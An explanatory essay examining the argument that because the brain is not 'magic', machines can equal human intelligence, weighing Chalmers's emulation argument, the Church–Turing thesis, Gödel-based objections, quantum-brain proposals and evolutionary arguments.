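# What comparisons between brains and neural networks can show about AI, and the argument that human thinking is not magic

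## What is claimed when someone says there is nothing magical about the brain?

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to match human abilities often argue that the brain is a physical system with nothing magical in it, so a machine should be able to do what it does. Critics answer that brains are very unlike computers, or that nobody understands brains well enough to draw that conclusion. The dispute spans neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, and it is needlessly hard to follow because people use the same short argument to support conclusions of very different strength.

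Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a short version of this argument at the University of Toronto's convocation on 6 June 2025. In the extracts that Shimabukuro (2025) published, he predicts that AI will one day do everything people can do. His reason is that "the brain is a biological computer", and he asks why a digital computer should not do the same things. He called this the one-sentence summary of his case. The Decoder, in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, reported that he put the timing at three, five, maybe ten years.

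With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The brain is a biological computer, and whatever people can do or learn depends on what it computes.
2. A digital computer can carry out any computation that a biological computer carries out.
3. So a digital computer could do everything that people can do.
4. People will keep improving AI until it does what line 3 allows.
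5. So AI will one day do everything that people can do.

Sutskever stated line 1 outright and implied line 2 in his question. Line 4 corresponds to his remark that AI will keep getting better, "slowly but surely", and it is the only basis for moving from "could" to "will". None of the lines implies a timeline of three, five or ten years.

### What "magic" can mean

Other versions of the argument use the word "magic." The essay *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about smarter-than-human AI, includes the line "Human brains are amazing things, but they aren't magic." How much someone denies by saying this depends on what they mean by "magic."

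The "magic" being denied can be something non-physical, such as a soul or a life force. The essay's example is the 19th-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who thought the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry". The essay contrasts his view with Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828, which used ordinary chemistry to duplicate a product of living bodies (though, according to a note in the essay, some historians give urea only a small part in the story).

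The "magic" being denied can also be something non-computable, meaning a process that may be physical but that no computer, however large, could reproduce. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, said in the company's podcast episode *The future of intelligence* (2025) that nobody has found anything non-computable in the universe, and he accepted the presenter Hannah Fry's qualification, "so far". The physical Church–Turing thesis is the general claim that a computer could simulate any physical process to any required accuracy. Anyone who relies on it has to defend it separately.

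"Magic" can also mean a mechanism that has not been discovered. LessWrong Wiki's *Magic* describes two AI researchers who said "X magically does Y" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, as a reminder that a problem remained unsolved. A Scientific American article on brain simulation called our brains "magical and mysterious", meaning that we still do not understand them despite all our instruments and theories.

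Someone can deny one of these and still accept the others. A person can hold that the brain is entirely physical and still suspect that no computer could reproduce some of its physics. Another can accept that the brain is both physical and computable but think that nobody has found its most important mechanism. Even a non-physical soul might follow rules that a computer could run, since nothing in the meaning of "soul" rules this out. An undiscovered mechanism is a special ingredient for a particular machine if human-level thinking needs it and the machine lacks it. Such a mechanism would not be supernatural, but the machine would fall short of human-level thinking without it.

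The If Anyone Builds It essay shifts between these senses when it goes from "brains are made of parts" to the conclusion that computers can in principle be built to do what the parts do. The premise rules out a soul, but the conclusion also requires that everything the parts do be computable. The essay concedes that scientists mostly do not know the higher-level patterns by which brains work. It responds that fire, astronomy and biochemistry all once seemed mysterious and turned out to have ordinary mechanisms. That record is decent evidence that thinking has a mechanism too, but much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will find it.

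Hassabis used the word "magic" more narrowly in conversation with James Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). "Intuition is not magic," he argued, since it is only a name for knowledge that the brain has picked up from experience and cannot spell out. He thought an AI system could, in the limit, model the process behind it. Here again, the claim that something is not mysterious comes with the claim that it is computable, and a reader could accept one without the other.

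### Five claims that the argument can support

Here, "a machine equal to people" means one that can do all the mental work people can do. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People can make at least five claims about such a machine, and each needs a premise beyond the observation that there is nothing magical about the brain.

1. Such a machine is possible in principle. This needs the premise that a computer can carry out whatever brain processes thinking depends on.
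2. Engineers can build one. The extra premise is that people can find a workable design and make it with materials and energy that they can get.
3. Engineers can build one with today's kind of neural network. For that, present designs and training methods must be able to produce everything that human-level thinking needs, with no special ingredient missing.
4. They can do so with a stated amount of computing, or by a stated date. This takes a numerical estimate of the computing required and, for a date, of how fast the hardware and the ideas will come.
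5. Such a machine is already here. The premise needed is a finding about existing systems, namely that their test results reflect abilities as broad and dependable as a person's.

The claims in this list need not be established in order. If tests established that a machine equal to people already existed, the first two claims would follow, and nobody would need to appeal to brains to support them.

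Sutskever separates the claims. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the way people learn is "a proof that it can be done". In the same interview he called it obvious that current models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that they cope worse with situations unlike their training. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also allowed that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the task harder. He still seemed to expect neural networks to succeed, with some better principle for training them. So he was confident about claims 1 and 2 but had reservations about the present recipe in claim 3.

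Hassabis took a similar view in early 2026. He described the brain to Manyika as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. He had no doubt that existing models would be the core of a future AGI, but thought it an open empirical question whether enlarging them would be enough. He did not think the systems of that time were close to AGI.

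### Neurons, artificial networks and language models

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites. When the incoming signals push it past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. A synapse is the junction where that output reaches the next neuron. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more likely or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect can change with experience, and such changes are a large part of how brains learn.

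Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts put a simplified neuron into mathematics in 1943. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts, they treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. The units in today's artificial neural networks descend from that idea. Each unit multiplies every input by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. With two inputs:

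output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

A common choice for f leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. With inputs of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. If the second input rises to 8, the total becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the output is 0. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear function, stacking layers would add little, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

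Training sets the weights. Suppose that for inputs 3 and 2 the unit produced 1 when it should have produced 1.2. The squared error is 0.04. Calculus gives the slope of that error for each weight, −1.2 for the first and −0.8 for the second, so raising either weight a little will reduce the error. Subtracting 0.01 times each slope from its weight changes the weights to 0.512 and −0.242. The output is now 1.052, and the squared error has fallen to about 0.022. This is gradient descent, which *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* compares to a hiker who gets from a mountaintop to a valley by making every step go downhill. In a network of many layers, backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights by carrying error information back from the output.

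A large language model is an artificial neural network, usually with billions of weights, that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Some have replied to this description that people are predictors too. Developers then usually train the model further on feedback and on tasks. In the version of this further training that Sutskever described to Patel, the model attempts a problem in perhaps thousands of steps, a grader scores the solution, and the score becomes a training signal for every step. Nobody writes the resulting procedures by hand, and nobody knows what many of them are.

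### Levels of description

Whether two systems do the same thing depends on the level at which they are compared. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three questions, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out as levels. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system computes it, including the representations and procedure it uses. The implementational level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure. For example, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator both add, but the child works in decimal columns using neurons, while the calculator works in binary using transistors.

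Marr's levels correspond to questions that can all be asked about the same system. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) distinguish them from levels of organisation, in which a whole sits above its components.

When Sutskever asks why a digital computer could not do "the same things", his argument needs the computer to match the brain only at the computational level, in what it achieves. Similarity at lower levels is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The Scientific American article compared two well-known brain simulations to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks, which have all the parts and roughly the right colour but do nothing. It may also be unclear which parts to copy. The philosopher John Searle, in a remark that opens Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience*, suggested that treating the neuron as the brain's basic functional unit might be like treating the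 molecule as a car's.

### Existence proofs and analogies

People reason from brains to machines in two ways, often in the same sentence. An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. Hassabis reasons this way when he calls the brain "the only existence proof" known so far that general intelligence is possible. An argument by analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), cites accepted similarities between two systems to support some further similarity. Its conclusion is usually more or less probable, never certain.

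Thomas Reid's 1785 argument about life on Mars illustrates the difference. He reasoned that Mars was likely to have life because it shares properties with Earth. Earth proves that a planet can have life, and no discovery about Mars could overturn that. But the strength of the case for life on Mars itself depends on which properties the two planets share and how those properties relate to life.

An existence proof also shows only that its own example is possible. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a machine that learns as well as a human, and can merge the learning of many copies of itself, must be physically possible, because humans and digital computers are both possible and one need only combine them. This is a reasonable guess. Humans prove that human learning is possible and computers prove that copying is possible, but neither is an example of the combination.

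A popular deep learning textbook combines the two kinds of reasoning. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need*, quote its statement that the brain is "a proof by example that intelligent behavior is possible", after which the textbook recommends reverse engineering the brain's computational principles. The proof by example holds even if brains are unlike any machine now in use, but confidence that artificial neural networks are the right machines requires a good deal of likeness when it rests on their descent from models of neurons. Sutskever's phrase "digital brain" also blurs this distinction, because it assumes the resemblance. In an earlier talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, he defined AI as "digital brains inside large computers".

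In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to sort such resemblances. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine* (2026) describes her positive analogy as the properties that two things share and her negative analogy as those in which they differ. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) defines the neutral analogy as the accepted facts about one thing for which nobody yet knows whether the other has a counterpart. Most of the entries below come from Fishman and Hancox-Li, and the open questions also draw on Sutskever's interview with Patel.

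| Hesse's division | Brains and artificial neural networks |
|---|---|
| Known likenesses (positive analogy) | Many connected units; learning changes the strength of connections; information is spread over many units; errors drive learning |
| Known differences (negative analogy) | Neurons communicate by spikes; dendrites transform inputs before the cell adds them up; backpropagation uses information from the whole network, while a synapse appears to change on local information; signals in most artificial networks run one way |
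| Not yet settled (neutral analogy) | Whether networks can learn as reliably as people do from as few examples; whether neurons do more computing than current models assume |

The earlier example can illustrate the entry on dendrites. If a dendrite lets through no more than 4, inputs of 3 and 8 give a total of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the unit that produced 0 now produces 0.5. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that programmers could often add this feature by changing a single line of code. Few have done so, because researchers adopt what works rather than what is biologically faithful. By their account, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had no biological inspiration. They also apply a list of six features that Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1998 as the minimum for a biologically inspired network. Artificial networks had two of them then, and Fishman and Hancox-Li found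 little change since.

Counting rows settles little, however. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that many shared properties do not by themselves support the conclusion that two things share a particular further one. The same goes for differences. A listed feature matters only if it is relevant to the ability in question. If spikes mainly save energy, lacking them would not prevent a network from thinking. If quick learning depends on a local rule at the synapse that backpropagation cannot match, that one difference could be decisive. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that moving from "human brains are AGI" to "ANNs can be AGI" (ANNs being artificial neural networks) is "yet unwarranted", though they grant that it may turn out to be right. Their conclusion concerns claim 3 and does not challenge the existence proof.

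### A forecast and a rebuttal

People use the argument in two ways. In Toronto, Sutskever used it to support his forecast that AI will do everything people can do. The If Anyone Builds It essay uses it mainly against the view that a machine could never be truly intelligent.

The argument needs to show much less when it is used to rebut a claim that machines can never do something. Such a claim rules out every possible machine, so a good reason to think that one such machine is possible is enough to undermine it, even if nobody knows which design will work or when. If a critic says that no machine could ever have intuition, it is fair to reply that people have intuition and people are physical, and to ask whether the critic has in mind a soul, a non-computable process or something else. But a critic who doubts that language models will equal people within ten years can agree that the brain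 is physical and computable. Supporting the forecast still requires evidence about language models and the ten-year timescale.

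## Does the brain being physical mean that a computer could do what it does?

Someone who says that no machine could ever think as people do is denying the first of the five claims, that a machine equal to people is possible in principle. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave one of the most careful defences of that claim. He calls it the emulation argument, and he numbered its premises so that opponents could see exactly what they have to deny. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

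1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine within centuries.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI within centuries, unless something keeps people from using that ability.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, so a kidney counts as one. He defines emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The obstacles in line 4 include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

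The first premise rests on biology, since every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense and Chalmers sees no exception for the brain. Someone can accept the premise and still believe that consciousness is non-physical, and Chalmers himself is sympathetic to some views of that kind. To reject it, an opponent has to hold that something non-physical also acts on the brain and changes what people do. Even then, a machine might be able to reproduce its effects. Chalmers finds little evidence for such an influence, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

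The second premise makes a claim about what is possible and a claim about when it will happen. The timing is a question for engineers. The claim about possibility assumes that a computer can simulate microphysical processes to any desired accuracy, and that an accurate enough simulation of a machine's microphysics emulates the machine.

A single neuron can illustrate "as closely as anyone likes". Suppose a steady input is driving the voltage across the cell's membrane toward a level 10 millivolts higher, and at every moment the voltage is rising at a rate of one-tenth of the remaining gap per millisecond. Calculus gives the exact rise after 10 milliseconds, 6.32 millivolts. A computer can approximate this in steps, treating the rate as constant during each one. Two steps of 5 milliseconds give 7.5 millivolts, ten steps of 1 millisecond give 6.51, and a hundred steps of a tenth of a millisecond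 give 6.34. Smaller steps bring the answer as near to 6.32 as anyone wants, but they require more arithmetic. The emulation argument relies on the assumption that something similar is true of everything in the brain that matters to behaviour.

The third premise is close to a definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by outputs alone. A system that reproduces human patterns of behaviour therefore counts as intelligent whether or not it experiences anything. The second premise is the most open to challenge of the three, because it depends on a general claim about physics that nobody has proved.

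### Two theses with one name

People often support that claim by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the mid-1930s. But their thesis was much narrower and concerned only what a person can work out by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for such an "effective method". It has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, a person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example.

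When Turing wrote in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. He described a machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and argued that it could do the work of any such person. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Logicians have good reasons to accept it. A Turing machine can carry out every effective method they have examined, and several very different definitions of "effective method" turned out to cover exactly the same mathematical functions.

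A brain might still do things that a clerk with a pencil cannot. The logician Jack Copeland, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that no result of Church or Turing entails that a computer could simulate the brain, even if the brain follows rules that science can describe. Turing's work implies that there are precisely defined functions that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example is the problem of telling whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always tell. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. Copeland considers it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions of this kind.

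It is easy to confuse the two claims. Searle (2002) traces much of the early excitement about AI to the step from "one machine can run any algorithm" to the thought that the brain might be such a machine. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini recalls his astonishment at finding this mistake in his own encyclopedia entry on AI, which said that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes". Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the thesis does not support the view that minds compute, which is an empirical hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

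The emulation argument depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is about simulating physical processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes bold versions of this thesis, which cover every physical process, from a modest version, which covers only processes that people could use to compute something. People must be able to set the inputs and read the outputs of such a process, and a fixed rule must link the two. According to the modest version, a Turing machine can compute any function that people can compute in this way.

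The modest version is well supported. Every computing device built so far is consistent with it, and the proposed exceptions are only theoretical. One is a machine, which nobody knows how to build, that performs each step in half the time of the step before. If the first step took a second, the machine would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds, so it could determine whether any given program ever stops by running it.

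The bold version is false if "simulate" means "reproduce exactly" and some physical events are truly random. If an endless series of radioactive decays were recorded as ones and zeros, the chance that any program would produce the same series would be zero, because there are vastly more endless series than programs. But this gives critics of AI little support. If neurons fire partly at random, a person's ability to do algebra is unlikely to depend on the exact random series, and an emulation could use its own random source.

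The emulation argument depends on close approximation. According to the encyclopedia, whether a computer can approximate a process as closely as someone wants depends on how the process behaves, how much is known about it, the numerical methods and the available computing power. The second premise is therefore an empirical claim. It has considerable support, since neuroscientists already use computers to approximate the known electrical and chemical processes in neurons. None of those processes appears to be non-computable, although an undiscovered one might be.

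The claim that a computer could do what the brain does is interesting only if the program could physically run. In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list. A finite list is always computable, whatever process first produced the replies, so in principle a computer could match anyone's half of a finite conversation. But a list covering every possible 1,000-character message from a 30-character alphabet would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

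### Three readings of "the brain is a computer"

Sutskever's version of the argument began from the statement that the brain is a biological computer. People use that statement to mean at least three things:

- A computer could simulate the brain.
- The brain works by computing.
- Someone could program the brain.

Most people would apply only the first of these to the weather. Forecasters simulate storms, but a storm does not compute its path and cannot be programmed. A basic pocket calculator computes, but its owner cannot program it. A laptop fits all three descriptions. The emulation argument needs only the first reading, so a correct objection to either of the others would not refute it.

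In his book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette argues against the idea that brains are programmable. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he defines programming as laying out instructions with a goal in mind. Evolution has no goal, and it does not set the strengths of synapses directly, since the genome specifies proteins and constrains development but contains no map of the brain. Learning is not programming either, because particular biological processes govern how synapses change, so a cat cannot rearrange its own synapses in order to play chess.

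Brette also objects to using the work of McCulloch and Pitts to infer that the brain is a computer. Their networks can carry out any logical function, but only if someone outside the network chooses the connection strengths. In a brain, the strengths change along with everything else, and nobody outside chooses them. Similarly, we don't call a pile of transistors a computer just because someone could wire it up to carry out any computable function.

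This is a convincing account of how brains get their wiring. Brette is less convincing when he extends it to people, arguing that they cannot literally be computers because they are not programmable. He defines a system as programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way, and people do follow written instructions. Turing observed in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". In any case, the emulation argument requires only the computer running the simulation to be programmable, not the brain.

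Brette's broader criticism is of the second reading. Middlebrooks (2026), in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts*, reports his view that coding, representation, computation and prediction are not enough to explain cognition. In his own summary in *The brain, in theory*, Brette complains that mainstream theories borrow their concepts from engineering and treat biology as mere "implementation", although nobody engineered living things. The book *Computational Theory of Mind* sets out the opposing view, that the mind is a computing system and the brain carries out its computations. Whether the brain computes depends largely on how broadly one defines computing. Piccinini, for instance, uses a broader definition than Turing's, under which the brain does compute.

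If Brette is right about this, line 1 of Sutskever's argument is false as he worded it. But Sutskever could replace it with Chalmers's first two premises and reach the same conclusion, because a computer can simulate a process that is not itself a computation.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raises a different concern in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). Brains are too complicated to study whole, so neuroscientists simplify them. Cooperrider's *Why the brain is not a computer* (2026) lists the simplifying strategies he and Chirimuuta discussed: analogy, mathematical description, and reduction to parts. Her book treats the comparison with computers as one such analogy, which lets researchers set aside much of a cell's biology and concentrate on the signals it passes on. Such a model may work well for a given purpose, but that does not prove that the brain literally computes or that the omitted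 biology makes no difference to thinking.

Chirimuuta's objection is a good one against anyone who infers the second reading from the usefulness of computational models. It also matters for the first reading, because it affects how much a simulation would have to include. If thinking depends heavily on the material of the brain, a simulation that tracked only spikes and synapses might fail to reproduce human behaviour. Chalmers's premise would still allow a finer simulation that included the cell's chemistry. So if the relevant chemistry is computable, the objection implies that emulation would take more computation, possibly far more, but not that it is impossible.

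### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Brette and Chirimuuta leave open whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that it could not, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books including *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems, precise enough for a computer to check every derivation. It is consistent if the rules never yield both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. That would amount to proving that G is false,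 so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

The Lucas–Penrose argument applies this to people:

1. Suppose that some computer program matches a mathematician's powers of proof. Everything that the program can prove then belongs to some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician reasons soundly.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its statement G.
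4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts line 1.

Since this would work against any program whatever, Lucas concluded that minds are not machines of that kind.

The problem is in lines 2 and 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To prove G, the mathematician must first establish that F is consistent. A second theorem of Gödel's shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and by line 1, F captures all the mathematician's powers of proof. F might be billions of lines long, and nobody knows how a person could establish that such a system is consistent. Unless someone can, the mathematician, like the program, can prove the conditional but not G. The philosopher Hilary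 Putnam made this reply in 1960, the year before Lucas published his argument.

A defender can answer that mathematicians are entitled to trust their own methods, but mathematicians have trusted methods that turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

Mistakes like Frege's raise a further difficulty. Gödel's theorem is about consistent systems, and real people contradict themselves. A program that imitated a fallible mathematician would also make errors, so its assertions over a lifetime would not form a consistent system and the theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replied that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, but programs can revise their conclusions too. Penrose concentrated on what mathematicians would accept after careful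 reflection. But an argument about an idealised mathematician who never errs does not describe anyone's brain, and an emulation only has to match actual people.

Even the idea that an unprovable truth reveals a defect in machines is doubtful. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and nobody takes this to show that other people's minds are more powerful than his. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped for the first, but his theorems do not rule out the second.

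### Quantum computation in neurons

Penrose also needed to explain what in the brain could do something non-computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed quantum processes in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. A quantum computer works with superpositions, in which its parts are in a combination of several states at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Engineers therefore isolate their quantum computers and often cool them to near absolute zero, whereas the brain is warm, wet and crowded.

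In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the relevant activity of neurons takes between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002 that he had modelled the wrong process. Their corrected estimate for microtubules was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least ten times too short, and they suggested ways cells might prolong the superpositions. Both estimates were calculated rather than measured in living neurons.

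The experimental evidence since then is limited and indirect. In 2024, for example, researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas if they had first received a drug that binds to microtubules. That fits Penrose and Hameroff's theory, but microtubules have many ordinary functions in a neuron, and interfering with those might have the same effect. No experiment has shown neurons performing a quantum computation.

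A quantum computer in the brain would not be enough to make thinking non-computable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream quantum computers solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones but compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot. Penrose therefore relies on new physics, in which gravity makes superpositions collapse in a non-computable way. Physicists have no accepted theory of this kind and have not observed such a collapse.

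Even if Penrose is right that the brain uses a non-computable process, Chalmers can argue that engineers might build an artificial device that uses the same process, since Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system. Chalmers could then still claim that a machine could equal people, but he would have to admit that a digital computer could not. Sutskever's argument would fail because it is about digital computers.

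### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, reach a similar conclusion without relying on exotic physics. The computer scientist William Rapaport sets out the case from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain will behave. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can model complex systems well enough to make such predictions.

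They argue that complex systems are hard to predict because averaging over time and space loses essential information, and because what a system does next depends on more than the last step or two of its history. Even an approximate model will fail, they say, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". If an error doubled every tenth of a second, for example, an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the thing being measured in about three seconds.

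Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem derives a contradiction from the assumption that one can, and Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable. They repeatedly say that no *known* or *existing* mathematics can model complex systems, then conclude that none ever will. To support this conclusion, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport thinks that people before Newton and Leibniz might have ruled out calculus in the same way. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that describes them as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

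He also replies that AI does not need a perfect model. There is no generic human brain to copy, so an AI only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability. People also get by with partial and imperfect models of the world. A self-driving car, for instance, does not need a mathematical proof of safety if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

This also makes the point about exponential errors much weaker. Two exact copies of a person, placed in rooms identical except for a slight draught in one, would presumably soon be thinking different thoughts, and both would still be intelligent. Under Chalmers's definition, an emulation has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, which it can do without predicting what a particular person will say at a given moment. Similarly, climate models are useful because they produce realistic weather, even though they can't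 predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day ten years from now.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim about language is also a reason for caution. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. In July 2023, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably already responded that way. If he is right, ChatGPT also counts against their claim that emulating the brain is the only way to produce human abilities, because it does not emulate anyone's brain.

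Their argument therefore shows at most that modelling a brain is impractical with present methods. That might still matter a great deal to engineers, since they could never build such a model if nobody overcame the practical obstacles, even if it were logically possible.

### Reaching the same result by another route

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that arguments about what makes brains special mostly miss the point. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that even if machines could not easily reproduce some feature of biological reasoning, they might do the same work differently. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could examine around 200 million positions a second, far more than any human player could, and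 it found winning moves without reproducing Kasparov's way of thinking.

This is a strong reply to Landgrebe and Smith's "only way" premise, and to any critic who lists differences between brains and computers without saying which abilities depend on them. It does not answer Penrose, because if some human ability were non-computable, no program could fully match it by any method, though a program might still succeed in most of the cases people care about. Chess is also a favourable example, because the rules are fixed and the winner is never in dispute. The existence of a second way to play chess gives some reason to expect one for other abilities, but each ability has to be considered separately.

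John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is a different kind of objection. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers convince people outside that they are dealing with a fluent speaker, yet the person inside understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His example assumes that the answers are good, so it puts no limit on what a computer could do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying in 1992 that a digital computer can "demonstrably" simulate the operations of the brain. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things. If it is correct, a computer that did all the mental work people can do might have no experiences, which would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it. But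 it would limit the computer's abilities only if experience contributed something to human behaviour that no unconscious process could replace.

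## Does the existence of brains show that engineers can build their equal?

Even if a computer could in principle do everything a brain does, people might never find the right program. To support the second of the five claims, that engineers can build a machine equal to people, we need a reason to think the search for a design is manageable. Many people argue that since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or a goal, engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

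The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in 1976, comparing the case to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers gave a short version as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spelled out the premises. Lightly reworded, they are:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
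3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept line 1 and are willing to grant line 4. Evolution's success is much weaker evidence for line 2 than it seems, because the only people who can notice that success are its products.

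### What observers can infer from their own existence

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only cases that produce observers can be observed. Suppose the universe has 10²² planets suitable for life. On the "easy" hypothesis, human-level intelligence arises on 1 suitable planet in 100, so 10²⁰ planets have observers. On the "hard" hypothesis, it arises on 1 in 10²⁰, so about 100 planets do. (Shulman and Bostrom use a starker contrast, between intelligence arising on most planets with life and on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.) Someone who at first considers the two hypotheses equally likely then takes into account that intelligence arose on Earth.

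The fact that intelligence arose on Earth favours neither hypothesis, because observers would see the same thing on both. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence arose, whether there are 100 such planets or 10²⁰. The fact would settle the matter if Earth were a planet picked at random. A random planet would have intelligent life with a probability of 0.01 on the easy hypothesis and 10⁻²⁰ on the hard one, so finding it there would favour the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁸.

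That conclusion depends on a rule for reasoning about one's own existence, and philosophers disagree about the rule. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses in which more observers exist.

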